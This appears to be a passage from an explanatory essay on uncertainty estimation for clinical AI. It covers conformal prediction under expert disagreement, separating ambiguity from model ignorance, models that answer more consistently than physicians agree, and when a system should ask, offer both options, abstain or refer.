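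The guarantee holds because, if the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the probability of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The set misses the right answer only if that probability is among the lowest ten, which has a 10% chance of happening. The 90% is an average over questions, so the sets can miss the right answer much more often on one type of question if they miss it less often on another.

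The guarantee applies only to the kind of label used to set the threshold. For example, a test might have two options per question, with physicians unanimous on half the questions and split 60–40 on the rest. If a model gives the more popular answer a confidence of 0.9 every time, majority labels set the threshold at 0.9, and every set contains only that answer. The sets then contain the majority answer 100% of the time, but a randomly chosen physician's answer only 80% of the time (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6), which is below the 90% target.

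The same thing happened with real dermatologists' diagnoses. Stutz and colleagues fixed this by drawing several labels for each case in proportion to the experts' weights. With ten draws, the ear infection would count about six times as "observation" and four times as "amoxicillin". In the two-option example, this lowers the threshold to 0.1, so every set contains both answers. That restores the guarantee, but it also puts a wrong answer in the sets for unanimous questions, because the model gave both kinds of question the same probabilities. On the skin cases, the fix raised coverage to the 73% target and increased the average set size from 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

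The repair also weakens the coverage guarantee. Copies of the same case are not independent, so if the target miss rate is α, the proof guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α. For a coverage target of 73%, the guarantee is only 46%, although the measured coverage was close to the target. Drawing only one label per case keeps the full guarantee but makes the result depend more on which labels happen to be drawn. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves the full 1 − α guarantee using all the labels by replacing p-values with e-values.

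All of these guarantees concern what experts would say. Stutz and colleagues never observed the patients' true conditions, and they argue that without them, covering expert opinion is the best anyone can do.

### Ignorance or several good answers?

A set with two members has the same weakness as a confidence of 60%. It could mean that both treatments are good, or that one is wrong and the model doesn't know which. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, show why a model's answers alone can't settle this. If p* is the correct distribution over answers and p is the model's, then

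cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

H(p*) is the entropy of the correct distribution, which is zero when only one answer is right. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the correct distribution, and they treat this as its ignorance. Suppose the model gives observation 60% and amoxicillin 40%:

| Correct distribution | Ambiguity, H(p*) | Ignorance, KL |
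|---|---|---|
| 60% observation, 40% amoxicillin | 0.97 bits | 0 |
| Only observation | 0 | 0.74 bits |
| Only amoxicillin | 0 | 1.32 bits |

The model's output is identical in all three rows, so no formula based only on that output can distinguish the rows. If every question has one right answer, the first row can't occur, and a wide spread of answers indicates ignorance. Most tests of confidence estimators use questions with one right answer.

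Tomov and colleagues then tested estimators on six small models. The scores below work like AUROC and measure how well each estimator ranks questions by the model's ignorance:

| Estimator | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several answers (MAQA*) | Several answers (AmbigQA*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
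| Linear probe of activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

The fall is large, but it depends on a strict definition of ignorance. The paper estimates the correct distribution by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each answer alongside the question's key terms. One example question asks which drug to take for type 2 diabetes, and metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all plausible answers. A model that always says metformin is far from any such distribution, though its advice may be good. Clinicians mostly need to know whether an answer is unacceptable, which could be easier to detect.

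It does seem somewhat easier, but having several good answers still makes errors harder to predict. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) counted an answer as correct if it matched any accepted answer, and uncertainty scores still predicted errors better on questions with a single answer. Treating the two kinds separately improved error prediction, by over ten points for some estimators on a scale where perfect ranking scores 100. Its models were also small, but *Why Don't You Know?* includes a limited test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, where estimators again got worse when questions had several answers or lacked context.

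A system would first have to recognise which questions have several answers. Staliūnaitė and colleagues did this from Llama 3.1 8B's activations with an AUROC of 0.73 on general-knowledge questions, but only 0.60 on yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence. The yes-or-no questions are closer to a medical dispute, though that dataset has only a few hundred questions.

The nearly perfect probe in *Mind the Ambiguity* seems to contradict this, but it detects underspecified questions that GPT-4o produced by rewriting clear ones, so it may partly have learned to recognise the rewriting. Staliūnaitė and colleagues raise the same concern about an earlier probe that compared original questions with clarified versions.

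### Models that don't hesitate where physicians do

Another problem in recent clinical tests is that models often give the same answer every time. Chandak and colleagues put each of their 50 dilemmas to 12 models ten times. Eleven of the models gave ten identical answers on at least half the dilemmas, and how much a model's answers varied had almost no relation to how divided the physicians were (the average correlation was −0.005). An estimator based on repeated answers would therefore report nearly 100% confidence on many dilemmas that divide physicians 18 to 7.

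Agreement among a model's samples shows how consistently the model gives an answer, but provides very little evidence of how many physicians would agree with it. This consistency isn't necessarily a fault in the advice, since a physician who favours observation might also recommend it ten times out of ten.

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when models judged how urgently a patient needs care, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Five emergency physicians rated each case, and they disagreed on 217 cases. None of the 12 models closely matched the physicians' ratings on those cases, and the models' answers were generally more concentrated than the physicians'. Some of this gap arises because the cases were selected for disagreement among these five physicians, and another five would probably have disagreed less. Of the 217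 cases, 133 are Reddit posts, which often leave out facts, and missing context more than doubled the odds of a split in Borgohain and Mariathas' analysis.

Models may be able to describe a disagreement more easily than they can reproduce it in their recommendations. In Chandak and colleagues' dilemmas, the models often mentioned values favouring each option but kept recommending the same one. A patient may find the case for both options more useful than the recommendation.

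### Ask, offer both, abstain or refer

The reason for the uncertainty determines what the system should do about it, and each response needs different labels:

| Response | When it helps | What the labels must record |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the missing fact | The question is underspecified | Whether the facts are sufficient, and which one is missing |
| State both options | The question is ambiguous | Whether each option is acceptable |
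| Abstain | The model doesn't know | Whether its answer is wrong, with every acceptable answer counted as right |
| Refer to a clinician | A clinician knows more or can find out more | How well clinicians do on such cases |

If the question omits the child's temperature, asking for it is clearly best. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, replacing the questions that the probe flagged with their clear versions raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on average. That gain assumes the patient can supply all the missing information. The test contained only vague questions, so it didn't penalise unnecessary requests, and a system that asked every time would probably have scored highest.

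For the complete question, the system should offer both observation and amoxicillin and explain how they differ. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) suggests that when several labels fit the available information, a set of answers may convey this better than one answer with a percentage. The reader still needs to know whether either option is acceptable or only one of them is right. A system can learn this difference from ratings of each option, but not from a majority label.

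Abstaining would be a mistake when experts are split between two good answers. A system tuned on majority labels might still abstain, because its answers to such questions were often marked wrong during tuning.

Referral can go wrong in a similar way. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a system that accepts the model's answer if the conformal set has one member and otherwise picks a suitable expert by comparing each expert's past answers with the true labels. The ear infection would go to an expert, who can examine the child and talk to the parents but will find the same two options in the guideline. If the "true" labels were majority votes, the system would have counted every past choice of amoxicillin in such cases as an error, and would tend to send the child to a physician who prefers observation.
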